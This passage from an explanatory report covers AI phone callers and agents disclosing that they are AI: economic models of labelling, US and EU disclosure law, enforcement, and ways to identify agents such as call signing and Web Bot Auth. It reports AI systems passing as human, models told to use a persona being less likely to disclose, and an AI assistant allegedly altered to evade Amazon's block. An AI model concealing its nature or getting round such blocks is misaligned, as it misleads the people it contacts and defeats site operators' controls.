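Labels can help the recipient even if only some AI callers use them. The woman in the earlier example stopped answering when ten companies added automated calls to her 3 wanted and 7 unwanted ones, because the share of wanted calls fell below her threshold of 0.2. Suppose the ten companies use AI callers, some of which show a label on her screen, and she ignores the labeled calls. The table shows what remains if a wanted call is still worth $4 to her and an unwanted one still costs her $1.

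| AI calls with a label | Unlabelled calls | Share wanted | Weekly result of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.15 | −$5 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.19 | −$1 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.20 | $0 |
| 6 | 14 | 0.21 | $1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.30 | $5 |

If four calls are labelled, 3 of the 16 unlabelled calls are wanted, so she stops answering them and the labels don't help the wanted callers. If two more honest companies label their calls, 3 of the remaining 14 are wanted, so she keeps answering and the three wanted callers can reach her.

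Those two companies gain nothing from this. She ignores all six labelled calls and answers the four unlabelled AI calls. If a call costs one cent to place and an answered one earns five, each company that didn't disclose makes four cents, and each that did loses one. Any of the six could earn more by removing its label, at least until she noticed. If one did so, she would be back at exactly 0.2, and if two did, she would stop answering. Companies are therefore likely to stop disclosing voluntarily unless a law or a phone company changes their incentives.

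A spoken disclosure helps less than a label on the screen, because she has to pick up the phone to hear it. Suppose each one costs her 20 cents before she hangs up. If *k* of the ten AI callers disclose, she gains 12 − 7 − (10 − *k*) − 0.2*k* dollars a week by answering everything, which simplifies to 0.8*k* − 5. She now needs seven callers to disclose, rather than six, to come out ahead. This result also depends on her recognising the disclosure at once and on every AI call being unwanted. If 2 of 8 labelled calls were useful, such as a reminder from her clinic, the labelled calls would be worth answering too.

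### What people infer from a missing label

When no AI callers use labels, half of the woman's 20 calls come from an AI. Once six of the ten AI callers use labels, only 4 of the 14 unlabelled calls come from an AI, or 29 per cent. She is right to think that an unlabelled caller is now more likely to be a person. But if she assumes that every AI uses a label, she will mistake the four unlabelled AI callers for people.

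Experiments with images suggest that labelling some AI content makes people see unlabelled content as more authentic. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half of them with images that were AI-generated or altered. For two-thirds of the participants, three of the six AI images had a label. The labels made those images seem less authentic by about 0.27 standard deviations, and made the unlabelled images seem more authentic by about a fifth as much. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 participants, also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Its labels also made people less willing to believe the accompanying posts, even when the claims in them were true.

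Explaining a labelling policy may not stop people from finding unlabelled items more credible. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes earlier research on warnings attached to disputed news, in which items without a warning gained credibility even after researchers explained the policy to participants. The effect in the German study was small, and people may react differently to a phone call than to an image. A caller can also exploit the missing label, for instance by telling a suspicious customer that an AI would have had to identify itself.

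Fraudsters have the least reason to use labels. If two of the ten AI callers are fraudsters and neither uses a label, fraud makes up 2 of the 20 unlabelled calls at first, or 10 per cent. Once six honest companies add labels, it makes up 2 of 14, or 14 per cent. An unlabelled caller is then more likely to be human but also more likely to be a fraudster, so the woman would be unwise to trust a caller with her bank details just because the call had no label.

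## What do disclosure laws require, and can they be enforced?

A company that discloses that its callers are AI can lose business to competitors that don't, so few companies are likely to keep disclosing it unless the law requires them to. California, the US federal government and the European Union all have relevant laws. Most of the American ones deal with websites, customer service or recorded messages, and they often don't cover an AI agent that calls a stranger.

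### The demand that machines identify themselves

In May 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, an assistant that phoned businesses to make bookings. It said "um" and "uh", which Google described as sounding natural. Critics called this human impersonation, and within days Google promised that Duplex would identify itself on calls.

In 2016, the computer scientist Toby Walsh proposed that autonomous systems should identify themselves at the start of any interaction. *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* (Stanford HAI, 2021) proposed that an AI should have to identify itself only if asked, using a "shibboleth", a cryptographic token that marks it as an AI and names the product. If the AI could learn, the token would also encode its ownership and training history, to help people trace who was responsible for it.

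A rule that requires an AI to identify itself only when asked does little to help people who never suspect the caller is an AI. The Stanford researchers would let software ask too, so a phone could perhaps check callers for its owner. But a fraudster's AI could withhold the token that identifies it as an AI, and the missing token would prove nothing because human callers don't have one either.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted something harsher, heavy penalties for anyone who makes or passes on AI systems that pass for human. In a 2023 essay in The Atlantic, he called such systems "counterfeit people" and compared them to counterfeit money. The comparison suits the damage to trust, because thousands of forged banknotes make shopkeepers doubt everyone's money. It fits Duplex less well, because a forged note is worthless and Duplex was calling for a customer who really wanted a table.

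The best argument for requiring disclosure by law is that it takes the sender only a few words, while silence leaves the other person to decide how much time and trust to give while mistakenly believing they are dealing with a human. Silence also harms people who aren't on the call. The woman with ten AI callers could keep answering her phone if six of them said they were AI, but not if two of those six stopped saying so. The argument for AB 410, a 2025 bill described in a California Assembly analysis, was simply that people have a right to know whether they are dealing with a human or an AI.

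A duty to disclose without exceptions would cause some harm. The Stanford researchers ask whether an AI crisis counsellor should have to disclose if it can help only people who think it is human. Someone who cannot speak may also use a synthetic voice to call friends, and shouldn't have to announce an AI each time. Even when disclosure is appropriate, a groomer who hears only that the caller is an AI doesn't know whose it is, so she has nobody to complain to if it wastes her time. To make someone accountable, a law would also have to require the caller to say whom it is acting for.

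### California's two laws

California was the first American state to pass a law against undisclosed bots. SB 1001, in force since July 2019, makes it illegal to use a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), the law applies only if the bot's user also intends to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Users who clearly disclose the bot are not liable.

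A prosecutor therefore has to show deception about both what the bot is and what it says. A bot that calls itself Jane but describes a shampoo accurately may well be legal. SB 1001 sets no penalty of its own, so prosecutors have to rely on the state's general unfair competition law. It also defines a bot as an automated online account, so it wouldn't apply if "Daniel", the AI that phoned a Brisbane radio host about property sales, phoned a Californian.

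AB 410 was meant to simplify SB 1001, but it had evidently not changed the law's conditions by June 2026, when the committee's summary of existing law still listed the old ones.

California's governor signed a second law, AB 1609, on 28 September 2026. It applies only to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue. They must not represent a customer service chatbot as a human, and they must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled. The disclosure must be in the medium the chatbot uses, so a notice on a company's website isn't enough for a phone conversation. The full text is in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

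When a customer asks for a person during business hours, AB 1609 also requires the company to make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or book a call within one business day. This makes disclosure more useful, since a customer who learns that she is talking to an AI can ask for a person instead. The committee's analysis cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81 per cent said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI immediately.

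AB 1609 is not limited to conversations that the customer starts. It defines a customer service chatbot as an AI that responds to people in a human-like way and provides service to existing or prospective customers in connection with a sale or delivery. If a large retailer's AI calls a Californian about a late sofa, the retailer probably has to disclose that the caller is an AI. It is less clear whether the law covers cold calls, and a court may have to decide. The phrase "prospective customers" suggests that it does, but the law also identifies customers by their account address, and a stranger has no account.

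Google is large enough for AB 1609 to apply to it, but its calls to groomers probably fall outside the law. The groomer isn't Google's customer, and the law exempts lines reserved for dealings between businesses. It also exempts hospitals' communications about care, appointments and bills, so a hospital's AI could call a patient about these without saying it is an AI, at least under this law. Penalties go up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Only public prosecutors can bring a case.

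### Other states

Utah's law resembles the shibboleth rule, because it requires many businesses to disclose that a customer is talking to an AI only if the customer clearly asks. Maine's 2025 law requires businesses to disclose that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable consumer would otherwise be misled into thinking it is.

Other laws cover particular products. California requires operators of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, to tell users that the chatbot is artificial if they might otherwise be misled. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must repeat the reminder every three hours. Users can sue under this law, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. New York requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, but exempts audio-only advertisements, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey,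 Carr and Atleson, 2026). The New York law therefore does not cover an AI voice on the phone.

### Consent under federal law

The main federal law on robocalls, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), mostly requires consent, not disclosure. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The following month, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the TCPA. The Act already restricted calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice, so the FCC didn't need a new law.

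A company therefore generally needs a person's consent before calling their mobile phone with an AI voice, and written consent if the call contains an advertisement. The message must begin by identifying the caller and must include a contact number. The company doesn't have to disclose that the voice is AI. Courts may read the Act differently from the FCC, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that they don't have to follow the agency's interpretation.

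Requiring consent can help the recipient more than requiring disclosure. Suppose eight of the ten companies whose AI calls the woman obey the law, and she wants none of their calls. If the law requires a spoken disclosure, answering every call is worth only $1.40 a week to her, because she still has to pick up eight times to hear it. If the law requires consent and she hasn't given it, those eight companies don't call, and answering is worth $3 a week.

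People often consent without meaning to. Someone who asks for an insurance quote on a comparison website may agree in the small print to calls from a long list of companies. The FCC wrote a rule that would have required separate consent for each seller. A federal appeals court struck it down in January 2025, three days before it was due to take effect, and the agency repealed it that July.

The TCPA also gives businesses little protection. The Congressional Research Service notes that it protects them mainly against automated calls to their mobile phones. Google's AI needs no consent to call a groomer on her shop's landline, but it does if she runs the business from her mobile, even though the call takes the same three minutes of her time.

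New FCC rules change how people withdraw consent to calls. The September 2026 draft, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), proposed letting people stop one kind of informational call without losing others, so a patient could refuse a clinic's payment reminders and still hear about appointments. The FCC adopted the order and released it on 1 October, and most changes are due to take effect on 25 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026). The order also makes it easier for banks to send fraud alerts.

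Less helpfully, the same order now lets a company choose a single way for people to opt out, such as a website, and ignore requests that arrive by any other route, as long as it explains this clearly in the call or text. If someone tells that company's AI to stop calling, the request may therefore have no legal effect, even though the AI recognized it.

### Does an AI call need an autodialler to be a robocall?

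The Congressional Research Service concludes that a scam call using the cloned voice of a relative in distress would not legally be a robocall unless the scammer also used an autodialler. But the FCC's draft order counts any call with an artificial or prerecorded voice as a robocall, no matter how the caller dialled it.

The law defines an autodialler narrowly, as equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator to store or produce numbers. An AI agent that works through a list of customers probably doesn't use such a generator, so if the Congressional Research Service were right, most AI agents could ring mobile phones without consent.

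The statute supports the FCC. It restricts calls to mobile phones "using any automatic telephone dialing system or an artificial or prerecorded voice", so either one is enough. The part about home landlines mentions only artificial or prerecorded voices, not autodiallers. A scammer who dials one person by hand and uses a cloned voice therefore needs that person's consent, as does an AI agent that makes a single sales call to a mobile phone.

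This reading also covers harmless callers, such as a man who lost his voice to illness and uses a synthetic one to call a friend's mobile. For this reason, the FCC proposed in 2024 to exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities.

### Proposals for disclosure on calls

That exemption was part of a wider proposal in the Federal Register that would have required callers to disclose an AI voice at the beginning of every call. Companies asking for consent would also have had to tell people that their consent might include AI calls. The FCC asked whether a special tone or an icon on the screen would work better than words.

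The proposal covered only outbound calls, so a company could still have used an undisclosed AI to answer its phones. Public comments closed in October 2024. The Congressional Research Service's May 2026 review of robocall rules lists the ruling on artificial voices but no disclosure rule, so the proposal had apparently gone no further.

A similar bill in Congress, the QUIET Act, would require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to imitate a human. It would also double the maximum penalties for some violations in which the caller uses AI to impersonate someone to defraud or harm people. As of May 2026, Congress had held no hearings specifically on robocalls in its current two-year term, which ends in early January 2027. If the bill hasn't passed by then, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

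### Political calls and free speech

Political groups object that the consent rule restricts speech. On 31 August 2026, the conservative advocacy group Club for Growth asked the FCC to allow AI or recorded political calls to mobile phones without consent. According to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), the petition would limit each caller to three calls to a number in any 30 days and require a way to opt out. Similar calls to home landlines have been exempt from the consent rule since 1992.

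Club for Growth told the FCC that AI calls would help groups reach more voters, in more languages. Opponents expected a flood of misleading calls just before the November elections (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). The petition was still pending on 20 October.

A limit on each caller doesn't limit the total number of calls a person gets. If ten groups each rang a voter three times in 30 days, she would get an average of one call a day, even though every group had kept to the rules. People called that often would probably answer fewer calls from unknown numbers, including calls from a neighbour canvassing for a candidate the groups support.

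The free-speech argument has had limited success in court so far. Political consultants challenged the ban on automated calls to mobile phones, but in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down only an exception for collectors of government debt and left the general ban in place.

Disclosure rules raise a different problem because they make callers say something they would rather not. American courts have often let governments require plain factual statements in advertising, but they are warier of rules that add statements to political or charitable appeals. A disclosure rule for sales calls would therefore be easier to defend in court than one for election campaigns. This may be one reason SB 1001 sets strict conditions on intent.

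### The European Union

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act is much broader than the American laws. Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI. The rule covers phone, email and chat, whether or not the AI is selling anything and no matter who started the conversation. AI systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime are exempt, unless the public uses them to report crimes.

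The other exception applies when it would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that the system is an AI. The lender's AI in China, with its synthetic voice and scripted replies, might have qualified. A modern voice probably wouldn't, since even people listening for an AI often miss one. But the test is based on an alert person, and someone who answers the phone while working may notice less.

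The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving some developers more time to mark AI-generated images and text, but it did not propose delaying Article 50(1). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A business that uses someone else's AI caller is not the main target. This could leave a gap if the business can instruct the AI to play a woman called Jane, since Gausen and colleagues found that such instructions make models much less likely to disclose that they are AI. To be safe, a provider could build in a disclosure that customers can't switch off.

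The table applies the four laws to contacts like those described so far. The last column assumes that the recipient is in the EU.

| Contact | SB 1001 | AB 1609 | TCPA | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI rings a groomer's landline to ask a price | Nothing | Probably nothing | Caller's name, but no consent | Disclosure |
| A large retailer's AI rings a Californian customer's mobile about an order | Nothing | Probably disclosure | Consent and caller's name | Disclosure |
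| A small estate agency's AI rings a stranger's mobile to sell | Nothing | Nothing | Written consent and caller's name | Disclosure |
| An AI emails a programmer to thank him | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Disclosure |

### Collecting penalties

Laws change behaviour only if people who break them expect to pay the penalty, and American robocallers rarely pay. The FCC can impose fines but cannot go to court to collect them, so it has to refer unpaid cases to the Department of Justice. Between January 2018 and November 2023 it referred nine, and the department actively pursued two. Neither body collected any of the penalties imposed in 2023.

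The following year went somewhat better. The Department of Justice won a $9.9 million penalty against an Idaho man who had made thousands of calls with false numbers. It also won a $10 million penalty against a company that had helped place billions of illegal calls, but suspended payment because the company couldn't afford it.

Disclosure laws are also hard to enforce against callers abroad. An American regulator can fine someone in another country, but it would need that country's help to collect. A large share of illegal robocalls, and possibly most of them, come from abroad, even though about 90 per cent of all robocalls, including lawful ones, appear to start inside the United States.

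Regulators have had more success with the phone companies that carry the calls. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the fake Biden call, agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million and to check its customers' information more thoroughly. A jury acquitted the political consultant behind the call of voter suppression, though he still faced fines and civil damages. Lingo was easier to influence because it was an established company that needed to stay connected to other networks.

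The FCC can cut that connection. Phone companies must submit their plans for preventing illegal robocalls to a database, and other companies must refuse calls from any provider that the FCC removes from it. In August 2025, the FCC removed 185 providers and then more than 1,200 others. In July, the FCC (2026) proposed tightening the registration rules. Phillips (2026) reports in *Fed up with robocalls?* that the agency voted on 19 November to bar several Chinese telecommunications firms from direct access to American phone numbers.

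The number of removals doesn't show how many illegal calls stopped, because some of the providers may have carried very few and a dishonest owner can register another company. Two bills in Congress would make registering again more expensive. The Senate version would require phone companies to post a $100,000 bond, while the House version would let the FCC require one of up to that amount. A company that let scam calls through could lose the money. Small honest providers would find the bond hardest to afford.

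### Proving that the voice was an AI

To enforce a disclosure law, someone also has to show that the caller was an AI. Most people don't record their calls, and their impressions are poor evidence because listeners often misjudge AI voices.

Detection software would help investigators choose which calls to look into, but it couldn't prove by itself that a caller was an AI. If most callers are human, many of the callers it flagged could be human too, as with Botometer.

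Business records are better evidence of whether a caller was an AI. An investigator who knows which company made the calls can demand its contracts with AI suppliers and its call logs, which may show a single "salesperson" talking to 200 people at once. American phone companies already have to help trace suspicious calls. Each must say within 24 hours which company passed it the call, and the process repeats until it reaches the original provider or can go no further. Such a trace can reveal who placed a call, but not whether a person was speaking.

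The TCPA makes proof a little easier because it treats recordings and AI voices alike. With prerecorded robocalls, investigators could show that thousands of people had heard the same words. That method doesn't work for conversational AI, which says something different on each call.

Some callers are neither clearly human nor clearly AI. The Stanford researchers expected customer service workers to supervise chatbots that turn a few typed words into fluent replies. SB 1001 applies only if a person is responsible for almost none of an account's activity. A company could try to avoid the law by having a worker click to approve every message, but a court would have to decide whether that is enough.

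### Which senders can the laws move?

A company has a financial reason to disclose that a caller is an AI if the expected penalty for not disclosing is larger than the extra profit from hiding it. That condition is *qF* > *g*, where *F* is the penalty for each undisclosed call, *q* is the chance of having to pay it, and *g* is the extra profit per call.

In Luo's study of sales calls, disclosure cut purchases by about four-fifths. Suppose a similar caller makes 100 sales in 1,000 calls if it hides that it is an AI and 20 if it discloses, and each sale earns $50. Hiding the AI then earns the company an extra $4 a call. The TCPA lets people sue for $500 for each illegal call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. If a disclosure rule carried the same $500 penalty, a company would make more money by disclosing as long as it expected to pay damages on more than one in 125 undisclosed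 calls.

AB 1609's effect depends on how courts count violations, which the law doesn't specify. If a whole sales campaign were one violation, the $5,000 maximum would wipe out the profit from only 1,250 undisclosed calls, and a large company might treat it as a business expense. If each call were a separate violation, penalties of $10,000 would make not disclosing unprofitable even if only 1 in 2,000 calls led to a penalty.

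Large companies are the easiest to hold to a disclosure law, especially one that lets customers sue. They have money to lose, regulators can find them, and their own staff may report them. Many smaller honest businesses would probably comply too, once their AI supplier built disclosure into the product.

Penalties have much less effect on a company with few assets. If it makes a million calls and has only $100,000, it can't lose more than ten cents a call, however large the fine. It would skip the disclosure to earn $4 a call even if it were certain to be caught. Threatening the phone company that carries its calls is more promising, because the phone company has more to lose.

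A disclosure law will hardly deter fraudsters, because they are already committing a more serious crime and admitting that "your grandson" is an AI would ruin the scam. Governments should be careful how they advertise such laws, so that people don't take a missing disclosure as proof that the caller is human.

The EU's approach may reach some dishonest senders indirectly. A fraudster who rents a commercial AI voice depends on a provider with assets and a reputation to lose, and if that provider builds disclosure into its voices, the fraudster has to find another one. This would make fraud slightly harder, but criminals could still run freely downloadable models on their own computers, where nobody can enforce disclosure.

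## Could AI agents carry identification that others can check?

Even a fraudster who runs an AI on his own computer needs a phone number to call anyone, and the company that supplies the number can check who he is. Agent identification builds on this idea with technical ways to check which agent is acting and on whose behalf, so that a groomer doesn't have to take an AI caller's word for it. No such system is in general use for AI phone calls, but phone companies already sign calls, mail providers sign emails, and some AI agents have begun to sign their requests to websites.

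### How phone companies sign calls

When a clinic calls a patient, its phone company can vouch for the number on the patient's screen by attaching a digital signature to the call. This is the first step in STIR/SHAKEN, which large American phone companies have had to use since 2021. The signature comes with one of three attestation levels, which the Congressional Research Service describes roughly as follows.

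| Attestation | What the signing company vouches for |
|---|---|
| Full | It knows the caller and has confirmed that the caller may use the number |
| Partial | It knows the caller but hasn't confirmed the caller's right to the number |
| Gateway | It can't verify the caller, for example because the call came from outside the network |

The patient's phone company checks the signature, then uses the attestation level and its own analysis of calling patterns to decide whether to put the call through, label it as likely spam or block it. Calls with full attestation are more likely to get through, and phones often mark them as verified. If a doctor rings from her own mobile but legitimately displays the clinic's number, her call may get a lower level and therefore be labelled as spam.

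The signature also helps investigators trace scam calls, because it records which company signed the call. Once investigators trace a call to the company where it began, that company must investigate its customer and stop any illegal calls, closing the account if necessary.

By early 2026, large American carriers had reached over 95 per cent implementation of STIR/SHAKEN, the call-signing standard, but only about 45 per cent of call traffic was fully signed. The standard works only on internet-based networks, and many smaller phone companies still use older equipment. International calls cause problems too. A patient who refused every call without a full signature would miss many honest callers.

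The system is credited with reducing spoofed, illegal and high-volume robocalls by about 11 per cent from 2021 to 2022. Its effect on total robocalls is hard to determine because the total also changes for other reasons. Phone companies are working on an equivalent for text messages.

Full attestation under STIR/SHAKEN shows that a caller has a right to the number, but not that the caller is honest or human. The system uses only a call's routing data, so it can't detect a scam or an AI voice. A fraudster who rents a number in the ordinary way may get full attestation for it. The attestation is also only as reliable as the company that signs the call. Lingo Telecom's settlement over the fake Biden call, for example, was for breaking the STIR/SHAKEN rules.

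Knowing that a number is genuine is still useful. If nobody else can display a bank's number, the bank's good record stays attached to that number, and customers who save it can recognise the bank's calls.

### How email does it

Email has a similar system in three parts. SPF is a public list of the servers that may send mail for a domain, the part of an address after the @ sign. DKIM adds a signature to each message, which the receiving server checks against a key the domain's owner has published. DMARC checks that the domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the one the reader sees in the sender's address, and lets the domain's owner ask mail providers to reject messages that fail.

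These checks make it hard for a fraudster to send email from a bank's exact address, but the fraudster can still register a domain that looks like the bank's and pass all three. An email that Alice's AI assistant sends from her account also passes, so the checks don't show whether Alice decided to send it, which is Monperrus's question. They mainly help filters, which can keep a record of each domain's email without counting one sender's spam against another.

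### What an agent's ID would contain

An AI agent is harder to identify than a customer with a phone line. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that an agent has no fingerprint or face to check, and that operators can replace one agent with another at any time. Most standards bodies therefore treat agents as running software and use cryptography to tie each one to the person or organisation it acts for.

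Thousands of copies of the same AI model may also be working for different people at once, and one copy may have a fraudster's instructions while the rest behave well. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a separate ID for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly a single chat session. The paper compares this ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that plane's maintenance history.

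The ID would hold a unique identifier and attributes such as the company running the agent, its safety certificates and any earlier incidents. It could also name the agent that created this one. That would help an investigator who found that one agent had launched hundreds of others, each to influence a different person.

A groomer can rely on an agent's ID only if it hasn't been altered on the way, it comes from the issuer it names, it belongs to the agent presenting it, and she trusts the issuer. Ordinary web encryption protects the ID from alteration on the way, and a digital signature confirms who issued it. The ID must also be tied to the agent's messages, because otherwise a fraudster's agent could present a copy of an honest agent's ID. Technology can't supply the groomer's trust in the issuer.

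Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs for AI agents for now. They think IDs are most justified when an agent makes financial transactions or contacts real people.

An ID for an agent doesn't prove that anyone authorised it to make a particular deal. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that a person sign a digital authorisation for a specific agent. Anyone the agent approaches could then verify that it is an AI, acts for a specific person and has permission for the action in question. People already do something similar when they let a calendar app read their appointments, but an agent needs tighter limits because it chooses its own steps and can do much more.

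### Checking the kennel's offer

The boarding kennel that wants a lower price from the groomer could use both kinds of proof. Suppose its owner signs an authorisation that lets his agent offer groomers ten dogs a week, at up to $55 a dog, until the end of the year. The agent then sends the groomer's booking system an offer of $50 a dog, with its ID and the authorisation attached.

| What the groomer wants to know | Can her software check it? |
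|---|---|
| Is this an AI agent, and who runs it? | Yes, from the signed ID |
| Does it act for the kennel? | Yes, by checking the owner's signature against a key on the kennel's website |
| Can it agree to $50 a dog? | Yes, from the authorisation |
| Does the kennel have ten dogs a week to send? | No |
| Will the kennel keep its word? | No, but she can prove what it promised |

The authorisation shouldn't show the groomer the most the agent may pay. If she can see that the limit is $55, she has little reason to accept $50, and the extra $5 a dog would cost the kennel $50 a week. Instead, the kennel's server could confirm whether the agent may agree to a given price. It should do this only for prices the agent has already offered or accepted, or the groomer could find the limit by trying one price after another.

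Identification also changes what the owner would lose by breaking the agreement. In the earlier example, he would save $30 by dropping the groomer. Breaking his agent's promise would cost him nothing if she couldn't trace the agent to him, and only $20 if she could. A signed record of the deal should make her claim easier to win. If it raised the chance of his having to pay $50 in damages from one in five to one in two, his expected cost would rise by 0.3 × $50, or $15, to $35. That is more than he would save, so he would keep the agreement.

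This works only because the kennel's agent contacts a computer. If the agent phoned the groomer, she couldn't check a digital signature by ear, and STIR/SHAKEN would verify only the number it called from. The agent could send the same proof by email or text during the call, but she would have to stop and look at it. Phone companies could also show the name of the agent's principal on her screen, if they agreed on a standard.

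### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for agents that visit websites, is further along. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft, which works in three steps:

1. The company behind an agent creates a pair of keys. It keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address.
2. Whenever the agent requests a page, it signs the request with the private key. It includes the web address and an expiry time, preferably no more than 24 hours ahead.
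3. The website fetches the published key and checks the signature against it.

A valid signature shows that the sender holds the private key matching a public key published at that address. The site can then recognise the same sender next time. A groomer's booking site could quickly answer an agent company whose enquiries often lead to bookings and limit requests from one whose enquiries rarely do.

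Agents can state a name when they visit a site, but anyone can copy a name. Websites can recognise some agents by their internet addresses, but those addresses often belong to a cloud company that rents them to many customers. A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake, and an agent can use one without arranging anything with the site beforehand.

Meunier and Major stress that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone has authorised the request. They also advise against giving individual people their own keys, because websites could then track them. With Web Bot Auth, the groomer's site can therefore check which company's agent is visiting, but not whether the kennel sent it. The site would need the owner's signed authorisation to confirm that. The draft also covers only web traffic, so it doesn't help with phone calls or email.

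### Who is using it

Meunier works at Cloudflare, which helps websites manage automated visitors, and Major works at Google. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published their text as a working-group draft in September 2026. An online guide, *web-bot-auth*, lists 30 April 2026 as the group's target for submitting finished specifications, so the work is late.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent already signs its web requests this way, according to Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Visa and Mastercard have announced schemes that build on Web Bot Auth to help shops recognise approved shopping agents. Another draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let agents publish a card with their identity, purpose and expected rate of requests.

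The American government's work has so far concentrated on agents inside companies. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a project planned by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that would show businesses how to tell agents from people, link each agent to a user and log what it does. The first phase leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, so it wouldn't help a groomer contacted by a stranger's agent.

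NIST's proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), still lists the project as seeking comments. In a post based on the responses, NIST observes that identity systems have had many of the same problems as agents for decades.

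A registry of agents and the people responsible for them is technically simple. *AICID* (2026) describes a working prototype for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each entry lists the agent's name and type, its model and version, and the human operator linked to it. A similar entry for an AI caller would give the groomer most of the information she needs to complain, if somebody had checked the entry.

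### Amazon v. Perplexity

Identification can also let a website block an agent. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. Browsers send each website a short description of themselves, called a user-agent string. Comet's string matched Google Chrome's, so Amazon couldn't use it to tell the assistant from a customer doing her own shopping.

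In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), demanded that Perplexity identify its AI assistant. He alleged that Amazon had blocked the assistant that August and that within 24 hours Perplexity had released a version that evaded the block. He argued that Amazon needed to recognise AI agents to protect customers' data and the quality of their shopping.

Perplexity had a practical reason to refuse. Amazon's terms required AI agents to identify themselves but also confined them to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An assistant that obeyed both rules could look at products but couldn't log in to make the purchases its user wanted.

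Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the main federal anti-hacking law, and in March 2026 a district court barred the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser from customers' Amazon accounts. An appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). It held that the user was the one accessing Amazon, because the requests came from the user's own browser and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon directly. In September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep the assistant out, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

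The ruling doesn't give agents a right to hide what they are. McCarthy (2026) points out in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court limited its decision to the anti-hacking law and to the way Comet works. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and Amazon can still enforce its terms against its own users.

Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, by a technologist who used to work at Mozilla, defends software that doesn't identify itself. Browsers have long copied one another's descriptions of themselves, which they send to websites, because sites give unfamiliar browsers worse service. Chrome's description, for example, includes the names of older rivals. Amazon sells prominent places in its search results, which an assistant can ignore. If a site could demand identification and exclude whatever it disliked,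 it could also exclude browsers that block advertisements.

The digital rights group EFF, which supported Perplexity in court, adds that large companies too often use the anti-hacking law against newcomers with useful tools.

These arguments are persuasive for a shopping assistant, but less so for an agent that calls a stranger. Comet's user had an Amazon account and paid for what she bought, so Amazon knew whom the assistant was acting for and could hold her to account. The assistant's visits also used Amazon's computers but not its employees' time. A groomer has a better claim than Amazon to know whose agent is contacting her, because she usually knows nothing about the person behind an unknown call and each call takes three minutes of her time.

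The dispute also suggests that services could get honest agents to identify themselves by treating identified agents better than unidentified ones. Chan and colleagues suggest that services could limit how many requests they accept from agents without IDs, but should not exclude them. If the groomer's website allowed three price enquiries a day without an ID, the limit would hardly affect people looking for a groomer, but a company whose agent sends her a hundred a day would have a reason to sign.

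Encrypted web connections spread in a similar way. Browsers and search engines pushed websites to adopt them until they became the norm, without a central authority requiring it. If the groomer's site instead rejected every agent that identified itself, agents would pose as people whenever they could, just as people stopped admitting to curl's maintainers that AI had written their bug reports.

### Honest strangers without an ID

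Identification can help recipients but hurt some honest callers. In an ordinary week, the woman in the earlier example gets 3 wanted calls, worth $4 each, and 7 unwanted ones, which cost her $1 each, so she gains $5 by answering them all. Suppose two of the wanted callers are her clinic and her employer, whose names now appear on her screen with a verified mark. The third is a neighbour who has found her dog and has no mark.

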